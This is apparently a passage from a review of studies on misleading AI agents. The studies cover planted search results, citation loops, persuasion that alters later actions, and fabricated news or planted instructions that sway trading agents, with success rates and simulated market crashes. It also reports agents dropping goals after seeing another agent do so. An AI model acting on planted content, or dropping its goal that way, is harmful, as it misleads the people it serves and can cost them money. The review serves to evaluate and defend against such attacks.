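To see what agents still took into account on the last page, Zhou and colleagues replayed runs up to that page and copied them. In one copy the agent carried on, and in the other it first had to answer whether the action should go ahead. With reasoning on, the question reduced harmful confirmations from 64% to 37% when the fact about the person was on the current page. When the agent had read that fact earlier in an email, the rate fell only from about 82% to 78%. They conclude that agents mostly fail to carry the fact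 forward, rather than knowing about the danger at the final click and acting anyway.

Forgetting could also explain part of the advantage of putting a warning in the instruction, which the agent can see throughout the task. It can't explain all of it, because the text warnings also worked better in the four-step pilot, where the agents had little time to forget anything. The pilot agents also did no better when both facts were on one screen, so they evidently had trouble combining the facts as well as remembering them. Rerunning the longer tasks with the earlier reasoning left in place would show how much of the problem is due to forgetting.

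Whatever the cause, it isn't specific to safety. Zhou and colleagues replaced the medical limits in 47 rules with limits such as a spending cap. When the limit appeared only on screen, the first DeepSeek build broke the new limits in 92.6% of runs with reasoning, compared with 52.6% for the matching safety limits.

To address this, Tang and colleagues had a second copy of the model review each proposed action and send back any it judged unsafe. A summarising step first turned the run into a general description, the form in which models recognised risks best. For Claude 3.5 Sonnet, this raised the rate of safe behaviour from 18.3% to 79.6%, compared with 55.2% for safety instructions alone. These scores don't account for useful work the reviewer blocks, so a reviewer that rejected every action would score very well.

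### Doubting a true warning

An agent can also doubt something it ought to believe. In *Four Bridges*, Casey, Simeone and colleagues (2026) had four agents play a game in which they chose among four rooms. Three rooms held food, which was worth more to an agent that didn't have to share it. An agent that entered the fourth, the "death room", lost a point. One agent knew which room was the death room. Three language models labelled the doubts that the other agents voiced about its warnings, and the game's log recorded which room each agent entered.

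In the runs where the informed agent behaved honestly, 237 agents received a warning. Of those that voiced doubt, 44% entered the death room, compared with 21% of the rest. Just over half voiced doubt, so roughly 54 agents doubted the warning and entered, 69 doubted it and stayed out, and 24 entered without objecting. A tester who scored only the messages would misjudge the agents that doubted the warning but stayed out and those that entered without objecting. The players were Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 and Sonnet 5, GPT-5.6 Sol, Terra and Luna, Grok 4.6 and GLM-5.2, so mismatches between what agents say and what they do aren't confined to weak models.

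The link between doubt and entry is only a correlation. Choices were also final, so an agent that had already chosen a room couldn't act on a later warning. A change to the rules gives better evidence that belief mattered. When Casey and colleagues told all the players that one of them knew which room was the death room, the share of honest runs in which at least one agent entered it fell from 88% to 0.4%. The informed agents also disclosed what they knew more often under this rule, so greater trust may not be the only reason for the drop.

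### Traps that need no false belief

Some attacks lead an agent astray without persuading it of anything. In *How Adversarial Environments Mislead Agentic AI?*, Zhan, Zhou and colleagues (2026) put false passages in agents' search results and, in other tasks, added invented papers that cited one another in a loop. An agent that followed the citations would use up its ten tool calls, whatever it believed about the papers' contents.

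| Model | Wrong verdicts when half the passages were false | Runs that entered a loop |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 36.2% | 25.3% |
| GPT-4o | 58.0% | 94.6% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 66.2% | 74.7% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 76.2% | 96.1% |
| Llama-3-70B | 55.3% | 5.6% |

Zhan and colleagues conclude that an agent's resistance to one attack barely predicts its resistance to the other. Their main statistical evidence is that a model trained to predict when one attack would succeed did little better than chance on the other, scoring 0.55 to 0.58 against 0.5 for guessing. But the model used features of the planted text, such as how authoritative it looked. Its low score shows that the two attacks depend on different cues, but not whether an agent that resists one will resist the other.

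The table is more direct evidence on that question, and it weakly suggests the opposite. Llama-3-70B hardly ever followed citations, so its low figure doesn't show resistance. Among the other four, Claude 3.5 Sonnet did best on both attacks and Qwen2.5-72B did worst on both. Four models, all from 2024, are too few to settle the question. It is still worth running both tests, because GPT-4o gave fewer wrong verdicts than DeepSeek-V3 but entered the loops far more often.

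## Persuasion early in a session and conduct later

An agent may read or discuss a lot before it does anything with consequences. For example, someone could argue politics with an assistant for an hour and then ask it to sort job applications. To test whether the earlier material affects later conduct, researchers record a model's answers and actions, have it debate or read at length, then repeat the same questions and tasks and count how many results changed.

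### Debates, books and tool choices

Geng and colleagues used four kinds of added context. In debates, two models with opposite starting views discussed moral dilemmas and safety questions for ten rounds. In persuasion, one model tried to persuade the other using a set technique, such as citing facts or appealing to empathy. For reading, they gave a model one of 14 political works, seven conservative and seven progressive, and asked it to summarise the passages that best captured the work's spirit. For research, they gave it only a title and had it find the material online. After reading or research, they tested the model on political topics such as gun control and immigration.

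| Model and context | Answers changed | Actions changed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, debate | 54.7% | 40.6% |
| GPT-5, persuasion | 72.7% | 43.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4, debate | 24.9% | 40.0% |

GPT-5's answers changed most when the other model argued from facts and data. The persuasion technique clearly affected answers (*p* = 0.004) but had no detectable effect on actions (*p* = 0.98). Answers also tended to change early in a conversation and actions later, so the gap between the two depends partly on when the tester stops.

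In the moral dilemmas, however, the "action" was a piece of writing. One dilemma concerns street artists who lack a permit for amplified sound. To measure the stated belief, Geng and colleagues had the model choose between two statements. To measure behaviour, they told the model it was the city official in charge and asked what it would decide. A second model then matched the decision to one of the same two statements. In the example they print, the official allows the show but caps the volume, the crowd and the hours, and the second model counted this compromise as support for the artists. It might have matched a slightly stricter compromise to the other statement, so some of the gap between answers and actions could come from comparing a multiple-choice answer with a model's classification of an essay.

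The reading and research tests used real tool calls. In the immigration task, the agent works at a border checkpoint and can list applicants, inspect their papers, and approve or deny entry. In the printed example, it denies a business traveller who has no documents, and the judge counts this as support for stricter immigration controls. An official with liberal views on immigration might well do the same, because the rules require documents. The identification problem therefore applies here too, with obedience to the rules as the hidden goal. It affects measurements of how much the agent's behavior changes less than measurements of its behavior at one time, because the rules are the same before and after the reading.

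### Do the same items move?

The first two columns of the next table show Geng and colleagues' figures averaged over the 14 works. The other columns are a rough attempt to account for chance.

| Model | Answers changed | Actions changed | Fewest changes after any work (answers, actions) | Estimated real change (answers, actions) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 10.4% | 10.7% | 2.0%, 5.1% | 9%, 6% |
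| Claude Sonnet 4 | 18.4% | 19.4% | 5.9%, 12.8% | 14%, 9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 13.0% | 27.9% | 4.0%, 23.1% | 10%, 9% |
| Grok 4 | 27.2% | 32.5% | 13.7%, 10.3% | 19%, 28% |

(For Gemini's actions, the paper's own summary gives 25.6%, which is still about twice the figure for its answers.)

GPT-5's two averages are almost equal, but the figures vary widely between works. After *Mandate for Leadership 2025*, a conservative policy programme, 31.4% of its answers and 16.2% of its actions changed. After Burke's *Reflections on the Revolution in France*, the figures were 2.0% and 12.8%. Equal figures for a single work wouldn't show that answers and actions changed on the same topics. If a model changes its answer on five topics and its action on four, all four could be among the five, or none of them. The two measures also seem to cover different numbers of topics, because the percentages for answers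 fit a total of 51 and most of those for actions fit a total of 39. To find out whether a model acts on its new opinions, a tester has to match answers and actions topic by topic.

Some results would also change if the model read nothing and simply took the test again. Let *e* be the chance that a two-way choice changes on such a repeat, and *r* the share of choices that the reading really changes. If the two are independent, the observed rate of change is

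*o* = *r*(1 − *e*) + (1 − *r*)*e*, so *r* = (*o* − *e*)/(1 − 2*e*).

The table's last column uses the fewest changes each model made after any one work to estimate *e*. This estimate is rough, because even the least effective work may have had some effect, and the lowest of 14 noisy figures tends to be too low. Still, it suggests that Gemini's apparent tendency to change its conduct more than its opinions could be little more than erratic conduct. Between 23% and 33% of its actions changed whatever it read, from Machiavelli to Marx. After the conservative works, 30% of its actions changed on average, but the overall balance moved by only 2.5 percentage points. About 16% must therefore have moved one way and 14% the other, whereas a persuasive book should move most of them in the same direction.

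Grok 4, by contrast, changed 10% of its actions after *The Second Sex* and 70% after Michael Oakeshott's *On Being Conservative*, a spread far too wide to be chance. Works that changed more of its answers also tended to change more of its actions, with a correlation of about 0.8 across the 14 works.

Geng and colleagues write in their abstract that changes in behaviour "align with stated belief shifts", but elsewhere in the paper they describe a partial misalignment and conclude that behaviour and stated beliefs diverge. The abstract's claim fits Grok's results after reading, and the broad pattern in which GPT-5 changed least on both measures and Grok most. It doesn't fit the debates, where GPT-5's answers changed more than twice as often as Claude's but the two models' actions changed about equally often.

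### What a repeat with nothing added shows

Other research confirms that individual answers can change a lot between repeated runs, even when the totals barely move. *Hi Gemini, Who Should I Vote For?* (2026) had a model recommend a party to each of 6,022 survey respondents twice. The recommendation was the same for 85% of respondents, and each party's overall share was practically identical. A before-and-after study would have found no change if it compared only totals and a 15% change if it counted individual recommendations, even though no persuasion had taken place.

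The amount of chance variation depends a lot on the model and the method. In *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation* (2026), when existing methods used a Qwen model to simulate survey respondents, the respondents switched sides in 14.9% to 18.1% of repeats, compared with 8.1% for people asked ten days apart. With a Gemma model, nearly every method produced a lower rate than people's. *Plausible but Not Valid* (2026) reports a test-retest reliability of 0.93 for GPT-5.4 when it plays survey respondents, compared with 0.78 for people. A newer model's answers may therefore need little correction for chance variation, but its actions could still vary more, as Gemini's seem to have done.

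### Persuasion about something unrelated

Geng and colleagues tested actions related to what the model had read. In *Persuasion Propagation*, Jeong, Houmansadr and colleagues (2026) asked whether persuasion on one subject also changes how an agent works on another. They first had an agent take a side on a question such as whether universities should keep tenure. A second model then wrote one sentence of at most 28 words to persuade it to switch sides, and the agent went through three steps meant to commit it to the new position. Finally, the agent got an unrelated coding or web research task. The agents ran on GPT-4.1-nano, Mistral Nemo 12B and Llama 3.1 8B, all small models far behind current ones.

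Since the opinions had no bearing on the tasks, the researchers used the agent's trace to measure how it worked. For web research, they recorded how long the agent took, how many searches it made and how many websites it visited. For coding, they recorded how fast it finished and how much it revised. Persuasion made the coding agents finish faster but make larger revisions.

In the main web research results, persuasion increased running time by 56% and the number of websites by 16.3% compared with a neutral text of similar length. Jeong and colleagues also ran the task with no text before it, and using that as the baseline gives a different result.

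| GPT-4.1-nano, averages per run | Nothing first | Neutral text first | Persuasion first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running time | 83.1 s | 61.5 s | 95.9 s |
| Searches | 2.51 | 2.47 | 3.13 |
| Websites visited | 2.47 | 2.08 | 2.42 |

Runs lasted 56%, or 34 seconds, longer after persuasion than after neutral text. About 22 of those seconds came from the neutral text making agents faster, and only 13 from persuasion making them slower. Compared with agents given no text, persuaded agents took 15% longer and visited slightly fewer websites. They visited more websites than agents given neutral text only because the neutral text reduced the number further. That difference was about a third of a website per run, and agents were told to visit at least five.

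Jeong and colleagues have a good reason to prefer the neutral comparison, because it should remove the effect of having had a conversation at all. But this works only if the neutral text is typical of conversations that don't persuade. Their neutral text cut running time by a quarter, so another one might have given quite a different baseline. Testing several neutral texts on different subjects would show how much the result depends on the one they chose.

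Running times also varied widely, with a mean of 96 seconds and a standard deviation of 71. The increase over runs with nothing beforehand has a *p*-value of 0.013, which is weak evidence because the researchers compared seven measures. The runs also covered only five web tasks.

Agents that changed their minds behaved much like agents that didn't. The 491 persuaded runs averaged 94.8 seconds and 2.41 websites, and the 259 unpersuaded runs averaged 97.9 seconds and 2.44 websites. The combinations of personality prompt and persuasion tactic that changed more minds did not reliably change behaviour more. In a smaller test with moral questions about queue-jumping, the persuaded runs were shorter, at 84 seconds against 105. Agents weren't randomly assigned to the persuaded and unpersuaded groups, so the comparison can't establish cause and effect, but it doesn't support the idea that persuasion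 changed behaviour by changing beliefs.

A judging model did rate reports slightly lower after persuasion. On a five-point scale, the persuaded agents' reports scored 0.20 points lower than reports written with nothing beforehand, and the unpersuaded agents' reports scored 0.10 points lower.

The "persuaded" label is also a doubtful sign that persuasion changed an agent. With no persuasion tactic, GPT-4.1-nano changed its stance in 80% of trials, Llama in 87% and Mistral in 38%. Llama changed its stance less often with each of the five tactics than with none. The procedure asks an agent for its opinion several times, and this repetition might itself change the agent's stance, since asking a model for a credibility rating can change what it does.

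In another condition, Jeong and colleagues simply told the agent before the task that it believed a claim. These agents made 3.18 searches on average, significantly fewer than the 4.42 made by agents told that they disbelieved it. Agents told to stay neutral made 4.35. Agents persuaded in conversation made 3.13 searches, close to the 3.18 of agents told that they believed the claim, but this was an increase from their baseline of about 2.5. The instruction also told agents to act in line with the belief, so it tests compliance as much as belief.

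### Telling a changed belief from sensitivity to context

A view about university tenure doesn't imply anything about how many websites to visit, so if tenure arguments change how an agent searches for something else, it is hard to call that acting on a belief. A better test would use an action for which the belief is a reason to choose one option over another, and would include arguments on both sides.

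Suppose an agent approves a share *a*₀ of applications with nothing added, *a*₊ after an argument for approval and *a*₋ after an equally long argument against. Half the difference between the last two rates, (*a*₊ − *a*₋)/2, is the part of the change that depends on what the arguments claimed. Their average minus the starting rate, (*a*₊ + *a*₋)/2 − *a*₀, is the part that any argument would have caused. If the agent approves 40% at first, 55% after the argument for approval and 45% after the argument against, the content of the arguments accounts for 5 percentage points and the presence of an argument accounts for 10.

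Geng and colleagues' political works allow a version of this calculation. GPT-5's actions moved 5.4 points in the conservative direction after conservative works and 0.2 points in the progressive direction after progressive ones. The content therefore accounts for 2.8 points, and a general drift towards conservatism accounts for 2.6. That drift may partly be a floor effect, because only about a fifth of GPT-5's actions were conservative to begin with, which left less room for a progressive shift. Either way, the content's effect is small compared with the 10.7% of actions that changed.

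A content effect can still come from something other than evidence. Geng and colleagues masked the sentences most relevant to each survey topic in some of the works, and the shifts mostly remained. Grok 4 changed 90% of its answers after reading the conservative texts, whether they were complete or had the 200 most relevant sentences masked. The model may have picked up the author's general outlook and applied it to new topics, as a human reader might, or it may have continued in the voice of the text.

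Conversations without any argument can change conduct too. In *Worldviews in Large Language Models*, Lopez-Sola, Chandaria and Laukkonen (2026) had pairs of identical models talk freely for 60 messages, then gave them surveys about the nature of the world and a set of harmful requests. Some of the models, such as Grok 4.3, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and DeepSeek V4 Flash, were newer than any that Geng and colleagues tested. After the conversations, the models described the world as safer and better, and they answered more of the harmful requests safely, except for those that already did so nearly every time. Lopez-Sola and colleagues accept that much of the effect may come from extended conversation itself, rather than from a kinder view of the world, since a conversation about arithmetic also made DeepSeek V4 Flash more resistant to harmful requests.

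Agents can also pick up conduct from examples. *Inherited Goal Drift* (2026) found that recent agents usually kept to their goal when directly pressured to abandon it, but often abandoned it when their context included a record of a weaker agent doing so.

A control conversation of the same length can show how much of a change is due to length alone. *When Users Change Their Minds* (2026) tested agents whose users revised their request over a long conversation. The agents scored 0.469, compared with 0.778 when the whole request came in one message. In a control conversation with the same number of turns, the user gave the final request at the start and then only confirmed that nothing had changed. Agents scored 0.734 there, so length explains 0.044 of the 0.309 drop, about a seventh. These studies also need a control for chance variation, which *Self-Anchoring Calibration Drift in Large Language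 Models* (2026) measured by asking the same question five times in separate conversations.

Even if an agent's action shifts towards the argument by more than chance or any conversation would cause, the agent may still be playing along. Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, tested this by giving Llama 3.3 70B false facts, such as that cakes bake at 450 °F. When the fact was only in the prompt, the model used it in practical tasks such as writing code for a smart oven, but often dropped it when told to scrutinise it or when another model argued against it. When the researchers instead trained the facts into the model with thousands of invented documents, it mostly kept them under the same challenges. An agent that acts on a claim it has just read may therefore not believe it firmly.

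Models abandon even correct answers when challenged, so giving way doesn't prove that a belief is shallow. *Who Flips?* (Nikeghbal, Kargaran and colleagues, 2026) challenged seven frontier models' correct answers to exam questions with an argument for a wrong one. The models switched in 17.5% to 97.3% of cases, and on average they switched 7.1 percentage points more often when the argument was attributed to the model itself. A tester who uses such challenges should also try them on things the model already knows, and compare how often it gives way in each case.

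Probing a model's internal activity doesn't settle the question either. In *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a probe to separate true from false answers in Gemma 3 27B's internal activity. They then gave the model a ready-made conversation in which an AI comes to claim that it is conscious. The probe's readings reversed on questions about the model's own consciousness, so it now classed previously false answers as true, but its readings on basic science questions stayed much the same. A science fiction story presented as fiction had a much weaker effect. Lampinen and colleagues think the model may be taking on a role that the conversation suggests. An agent playing a convinced character could answer and act as that character would, with matching internal activity, then stop when the conversation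 changes. Testing the agent again after an unrelated task, and in a new session that keeps only its saved notes, would show how long the change lasts.

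## Trading agents and false news: counting the loss

A trading agent reads prices and news, then buys, sells or holds. If a false story changes its decision, a tester can look up the size of the resulting order and its effect on the account. Trading therefore provides a measure of harm in money, which most of the earlier designs lack.

### From a headline to a loss

Ren, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Agent Observability in Finance*, describe an invented case. On day 1, an agent reads an altered headline and stores the belief that a chipmaker's prospects are good. It therefore orders 2,000 shares on day 3 and another 1,000 on day 5. The position loses money, which prompts a review on day 9. A tester who checked only the trades on day 1 would have found nothing wrong. To trace the loss, a reviewer needs dated records of what the agent read and stored, the reason for each order, and the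 broker's statement. Ren and colleagues found no study of trading agents that records everything needed to reconstruct a single decision.

Most studies measure one or two links of this chain.

| Link | Usual measure |
|---|---|
| Item read | Share of the items the agent retrieved that were false |
| Decision changed | Attack success rate, here the share of decisions that differ from a clean run |
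| Size of the order | Value of the shares the agent ordered |
| Return lost | Return in the clean run minus return in the misleading run |

Let *e* be the chance that the agent reads a false item, *c* the chance that reading it changes the agent's decision, *Q* the value of the resulting order, and *m* the share of that value the trade loses. The expected loss is *ecQm*. With *e* = 50%, *c* = 62%, *Q* = $16,000 and *m* = 2%, it is about $99. The first three terms depend on the agent and its news feed, but *m* depends mostly on the market and is negative when the price moves in the agent's favour.

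*AutoRedTrader* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) fed false news to a Bitcoin-trading agent on each of 60 days in 2023 and reported an exposure rate of 69%. By the paper's own formula, this is the share of retrieved items that were false. Ren and colleagues instead describe it as the share of false items that reached the agent's decision. Under the formula, an agent that retrieved 69 false items and 31 true ones would score 69% even if another 900 false items never reached it.

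Liu and colleagues' false-news attack changed 16 of the 60 decisions (26.7%). A rival method had a higher exposure rate, 73%, but changed only 9, so getting a story read is not enough to change a decision. Liu and colleagues' attack also rewrote the agent's own instructions, for example to make it overconfident. Someone who can only publish news couldn't do that. Without those rewrites, the attack changed 14 decisions.

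### Fabricated news against planted instructions

*Fake News, Real Crashes* (Wang and Saxena, 2026) is the most detailed study of changed decisions. Its main agent is a short program built around GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024. The agent receives a stock's price and technical indicators, its own position and cash, and some news, with instructions to trade with the trend. It replies with an action and a number of shares. Across all experiments, Wang and Saxena collected about 10,000 decisions on 15 US stocks.

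The main comparison used 25 pieces of fabricated news and 20 planted instructions, each tried ten times on each stock. The news changed the agent's decision in 61.7% of 3,750 runs, and the instructions changed it in 13.8% of 3,000. Some of the instructions told the agent to misuse tools it didn't have, and excluding them raises the rate for instructions to 16.2%. The gap resembles the one Dong and colleagues found for research agents, which resisted planted instructions far better than false claims.

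A single concrete claim about the company worked best, at 79.1%, and vague statements about investors' mood worked worst, at 50.7%. One of the five news techniques was partly an instruction, because it told the agent to consider only the evidence listed. Leaving it out raises the average to 64%, so that technique doesn't explain the gap.

The agent's situation mattered more than the technique. The average attack success rate ranged from 34% for Microsoft to 87% for Amazon. A fake panel of technical indicators changed 91% of decisions when the agent had planned to hold, but only 12% when it had planned to buy. In a smaller test, instructing the agent to trade conservatively instead of aggressively cut the average success rate from 70% to 28%. No false item changed the agent's decision when it already owned the stock, because it planned to sell anyway. An attack success rate therefore depends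 on the agent, its instructions and the state of the market on the day of the test.

Two stories changed the decision on every stock in every run. One reported the arrest of the chief executive, and the other reported the resignation of a finance chief over inflated revenue. Wang and Saxena also placed a false item among as many as 240 other headlines, and the attack still succeeded every time. But the extra headlines were general market commentary, and none contradicted the false claim.

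### What counts as a changed decision

Wang and Saxena counted a success whenever the action or the number of shares differed from one clean baseline run. This definition includes purchases the agent cancels as well as those it makes, but it also includes differences due to chance.

As in the chart tests, chance differences can be mistaken for an effect. If an agent makes its usual choice 80% of the time and one alternative the other 20%, two clean runs will disagree in 2 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 32% of cases, which is more than the 26.7% in the Bitcoin study. Liu and colleagues compared their attacks with a single clean sequence, and did not report which model the agent used or how often it repeats its own decisions. Ren and colleagues cite an experiment in which frontier models repeated themselves on identical inputs only 50% to 96% of the time. A trading agent also carries its memory and holdings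 forward, so one chance difference can cause several more on later days.

Repeating the clean runs shows how often decisions change by chance. Wang and Saxena ran the clean task ten times for each stock at the same randomness setting as the attacks. No stock's decision changed in the 150 runs, so chance can't explain the 62%. They report this check only for GPT-4o-mini. They couldn't adjust GPT-5's randomness, so they used the majority decision from three clean runs as its baseline, and its score may include some chance differences.

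The clean reruns also added no text, so they can't rule out that any extra block of news would unsettle an agent. But the changes in decision were too one-sided for that to explain them. In 990 runs with false reports of particular events, the agent changed its decision 543 times, and 474 of those changes (87%) were to the exact trade the report pointed to. In another 60, the agent had been going to buy, and bad news made it hold instead. Only 9 went the opposite way, so nearly all were directed failures or close to it.

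### Credibility cues and a label that gives the answer away

Removing a few words from the story about the arrested chief executive, either its named source or the words that made it sound urgent, cut its success from 100% to 0%. Wang and Saxena conclude that the agent responds more to surface signs of credibility than to the claim itself.

That conclusion rests on one story about one stock, with five runs per version. Since the agent almost never varies on identical inputs, five runs provide little more evidence than one. An agent can also reasonably give less weight to a claim with no source. One of the edits also removed the mention of a trading halt, which is part of what the story claims. Zhu and colleagues' research agents, tested on 100 tasks, responded much more gradually to a less prestigious publisher.

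In the main experiment, Wang and Saxena put the false news under a label marking it as adversarial, so the 62% comes from an agent that acted on the news despite the label. They then took the 12 stories that had worked best and compared the labelled version of each with one presented as an ordinary headline at the top of the news.

| Model | Marked as adversarial | Blended into the news |
|---|---|---|
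| GPT-4o-mini | 34% | 60% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 70% | 70% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 67% | 72% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0% | 46% |

Claude Sonnet 4.6 looks immune in the first column because the label marked which item to ignore. Anyone who chose the model based on that column would be relying on an ability the test didn't measure. When Wang and Saxena removed the label, they also moved the story from the end of the news to the beginning, so the 46-point difference can't be attributed to the label alone. They removed the label only for false news, which complicates the comparison with planted instructions, because some of those might have succeeded without it too.

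### Models, teams and the need for true headlines

Larger models did somewhat better. Five of the strongest attacks, all with the label, succeeded 65.3% of the time against GPT-4o-mini, 44.0% against GPT-4o and 45.0% against GPT-5. GPT-5 fell for hard claims less often than GPT-4o (43% against 93%), but it fell for the fake indicators 60% of the time, while GPT-4o never did. Wang and Saxena mostly tested cheap, fast models, reasoning that small investors would use them, so their results are weak evidence about the best models of late 2026.

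The way agents worked together made a larger difference. Wang and Saxena compared a single GPT-4o-mini trader with three kinds of team on eight stocks.

| Structure | Success against the lone trader's clean decision | Success against the team's own clean decision |
|---|---|---|
| Lone trader | 75% | 75% |
| News analyst, then risk reviewer, then trader | 28.5% | 31.0% |
| Three analysts report to an aggregator, then trader | 9.0% | 9.5% |
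| Three analysts debate, then trader | 74.5% | 83.5% |

Debate among the analysts did not protect the trader from the false story, apparently because the analysts persuaded each other into a consensus that the trader then followed. With an aggregator, the false story still appeared in the analysts' reports every time, but the trader received a hedged summary and usually did not change its decision.

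A low score could mean that the aggregator checks claims well or that it plays down every dramatic report, true or false. Wang and Saxena's clean feed can't show which, because it prompted a trade on only one of the eight stocks. To find out, they would have to show the same teams a genuine report of an arrest and see whether the teams sold.

Let *t* be the share of true headlines that change an agent's trade, and *f* the share of matching false headlines that do. An agent that never reads the news has a perfect *f* of 0, but its *t* is also 0. An agent with *t* = *f* = 60% reacts to news but can't tell true from false. Only the difference *t* − *f* measures discernment. If a true and a false headline read alike, an agent with nothing to check them against can't score above zero, because anything that leads it to act on the true one will also lead it to act on the false one. A fair test therefore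 needs true headlines as controls and a source to check headlines against, such as a second outlet or a company filing.

Researchers can estimate how much a trading agent loses by ignoring the news. Rizvani, Apruzzese and Laskov (2026), in *Adversarial News and Lost Profits*, built a trading system that combines a price forecast with a language model's score for how positive each day's headlines are. Over 14 months and ten stocks, it returned 7.9% without the headlines and 19.2% with them. They then tested attacks that altered the headlines for one stock on one day. In the version with the larger effect, an attack lowered the return by about 3.7 percentage points on average. Someone who switched off the news to avoid such an attack would give up 11.3 points, about three times as much.

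### When money misleads

When orders differ in size, money is a better measure than the percentage of decisions changed, because ten changed orders for one share each matter less than one changed order for 10,000 shares. In Wang and Saxena's simulated accounts, which each held $10,000 and could borrow another $10,000, a false story urging a purchase led the agent to order about $16,000 of shares, or 80% of its buying power. This figure measures the money put at risk rather than the loss. An agent that sizes all its purchases this way would order as much after a true story.

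The profits and losses are much harder to interpret. A single false item left the account slightly better off on average, by $30 if it was good news and $125 if it was bad. Wang and Saxena then repeated the false news over two months for six stocks. False good news left accounts $1,309 better off on average, mainly because of a $4,904 gain on Micron, while false bad news left them $309 worse off. Although the repeated good news made money on average, it also deepened the worst fall in account value by an average of 7.9 percentage points, a risk that neither the owner nor the agent's strategy had called for.

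Luck had an even larger effect in the Bitcoin study. The agent earned 23.5% with clean news and 22.3% under Liu and colleagues' attack, and they cite this drop as supporting evidence of harm. But the three rival attacks, which changed between 9 and 13 decisions, raised the return to between 39.9% and 52.7%. Including partial versions of Liu and colleagues' attack and one run with a defence, eight of the ten attacked runs earned more than the clean run, though the extra profit did not make the agent any safer.

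Limits on how much an agent can hold may also hide changed decisions. Yan, Mei and colleagues (2025), in *TradeTrap*, gave agents $5,000 to trade about 100 large US stocks over one October. An adaptive agent, which chose its own tools and steps, returned 7.8% with no news, 11.6% with true news and 5.3% with false news. Its return was therefore 6.3 percentage points lower with false news than with true news. Losing the benefit of true news accounts for 3.8 of those points, and the other 2.5 are a loss compared with having no news.

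A second agent, which followed a fixed procedure, returned 5.8% with false news, and its account value fluctuated much less. Yan and colleagues say that its stable returns hid decisions driven by the false stories, and that it was protected by its structure rather than by any resistance to misinformation. This is plausible, since the agent had only 27% of its money invested on average and never more than about 19% in one stock. But their comparison gives only returns and risk for this agent. It doesn't include a count of changed decisions or a matching run without false news. The adaptive agent's loss is also uncertain, because at its peak it had nearly 80% of its money in one stock. An 8% move in that stock would shift its return by about as much as the false news did.

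Rizvani and colleagues dealt with luck better by testing nearly every combination of stock and day. One attack hid true evidence by replacing letters in the company's name with lookalikes, so that the model failed to connect the headline with the stock. The other added false evidence, an invisible claim about losses and layoffs. The main system used FinBERT, a small language model for finance, and the worst attack on it cut the return by 17.7 percentage points. That still left a profit of about 1.5%, so the owner might not have suspected anything. The worst loss was 7.6 points with GPT-5 and 2.4 with o3. The paper's abstract calls these annual returns, although the test lasted 14 months.

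Oddly, interfering with one stock for one day lowered the 14-month return by an average of 3.7 points. A small change to one trade alters the cash available for later ones, but it should help about as often as it hurts. The clean run, which returned 19.2%, may have been lucky. If most similar sequences of trades would have earned around 15%, almost any disturbance would lower the return. Rizvani and colleagues could check this by making a harmless change on each day, such as buying one share fewer, and measuring the average effect. Rerunning an identical clean test can't show whether the original result was lucky.

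### Four old hoaxes and a market full of agents

In *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?*, Wang and Saxena (2026) gave three models a 300-share position and replayed hoaxes that had moved real markets. They also showed the models an invented, unsourced report of an investigation into the company's accounts. The table gives the proportion of decisions in which each model sold.

| False item | GPT-5.6 Luna | DeepSeek V4 Flash | Gemini 3.5 Flash |
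|---|---|---|---|
| Invented report of an investigation | 77% | 100% | 100% |
| Forged Emulex press release, 2000 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Hacked Associated Press tweet, 2013 | under 4% | 99% | 96% |
| Report of an explosion at the Pentagon, 2023 | under 4% | 99% | 90% |
| Fake Eli Lilly tweet, 2022 | 0% | 25% | 97% |

Luna never traded without a headline, so its sales must be a response to the news. The other two sometimes sold because the price had fallen. DeepSeek did so 89% of the time when the price had dropped 6% and its position was already losing money. A tester who showed DeepSeek false news only in a falling market would blame the news for many sales DeepSeek would have made anyway.

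The Associated Press tweet, which falsely reported that explosions at the White House had injured Barack Obama, shows how a model's memory of an event can distort a replay of it. Wang and Saxena replaced Obama's name with "the President" for the main test. With the original name, Gemini sold in only 28% of decisions, and most of its other replies mentioned the 2013 hack or called the item a hoax. Gemini had recognised a famous case, which wouldn't help it with new false reports. Luna usually held pending confirmation of the news, although it sold every time on the forged press release.

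A sale doesn't show that the model believed the story, since selling can make sense even when the report is probably false. Order size could be better evidence of belief, because a cautious trader might sell only part of a position on a doubtful report. But the models sold all or nearly all their shares, even when the report cited no source.

Wang and Saxena then put simulated agents with these selling habits into an artificial market. On its own, the false report of an investigation lowered the price by 0.1%. With 400 agents reading the news, the price fell by about 9.6%, and the agents' owners lost 5.2% of their holdings compared with keeping the shares. Financial loss is a much better measure of harm here than in a single account, because the agents' own sales drive down the price they receive. The number of agents needed for a crash depends on how easily the market absorbs sales, and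 Wang and Saxena's resembles the market for a thinly traded stock.

A rule that froze new orders after a sharp fall, without waiting for a model to respond, cut the drop from 9.6% to 1.1%. A rule that barred each agent from trading after it lost 3% cut the drop to 3.6%. But when the researchers made agents sell automatically at the same 3% loss, each round of sales triggered the next, and the price fell by more than half in 400 of 450 simulated shocks.

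Another test used true news that lowered the stock's real value by 8%. The 400 agents pushed the price a further 9.6% to 11.1% below that new value, and their owners ended 4.2 to 5.9 points behind investors who had kept their shares. The false report had cost them about as much, so most of the loss came from the agents all selling at once, whether or not the news was true.

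## Does the test material resemble what agents meet in use?

What readers can learn about agents in use from a test of misleading content depends on the false material in the test. An agent might resist a clumsy forgery in the test but be misled by a better one in use, or it might be misled in the test by a false page that no real search would return. To apply a result to agents in use, readers need to know how the testers made the material and how it reached the agent.

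A realistic poisoned corpus needs six properties.

| Property | Why it matters | How to check it |
|---|---|---|
| Content that is really false | An agent that accepts a true claim has not been misled. | Have people compare a random sample with official records, and count "unverifiable" separately from "false". |
| A plausible source | Agents respond to who seems to be speaking. | See whether people or software can tell planted texts from genuine ones of the same kind. |
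| A plausible route to the agent | A false page does no harm if the agent never reads it. | Run real searches and record how often they return a page that an outsider could write or edit. |
| A realistic share of all documents | One false page among ten is a different problem from nine. | Count the planted share of the corpus and of what the agent retrieves. |
| True evidence elsewhere | Without it, even a careful agent may have no way to avoid the error. | Confirm that people can find the right answer in the same corpus. |
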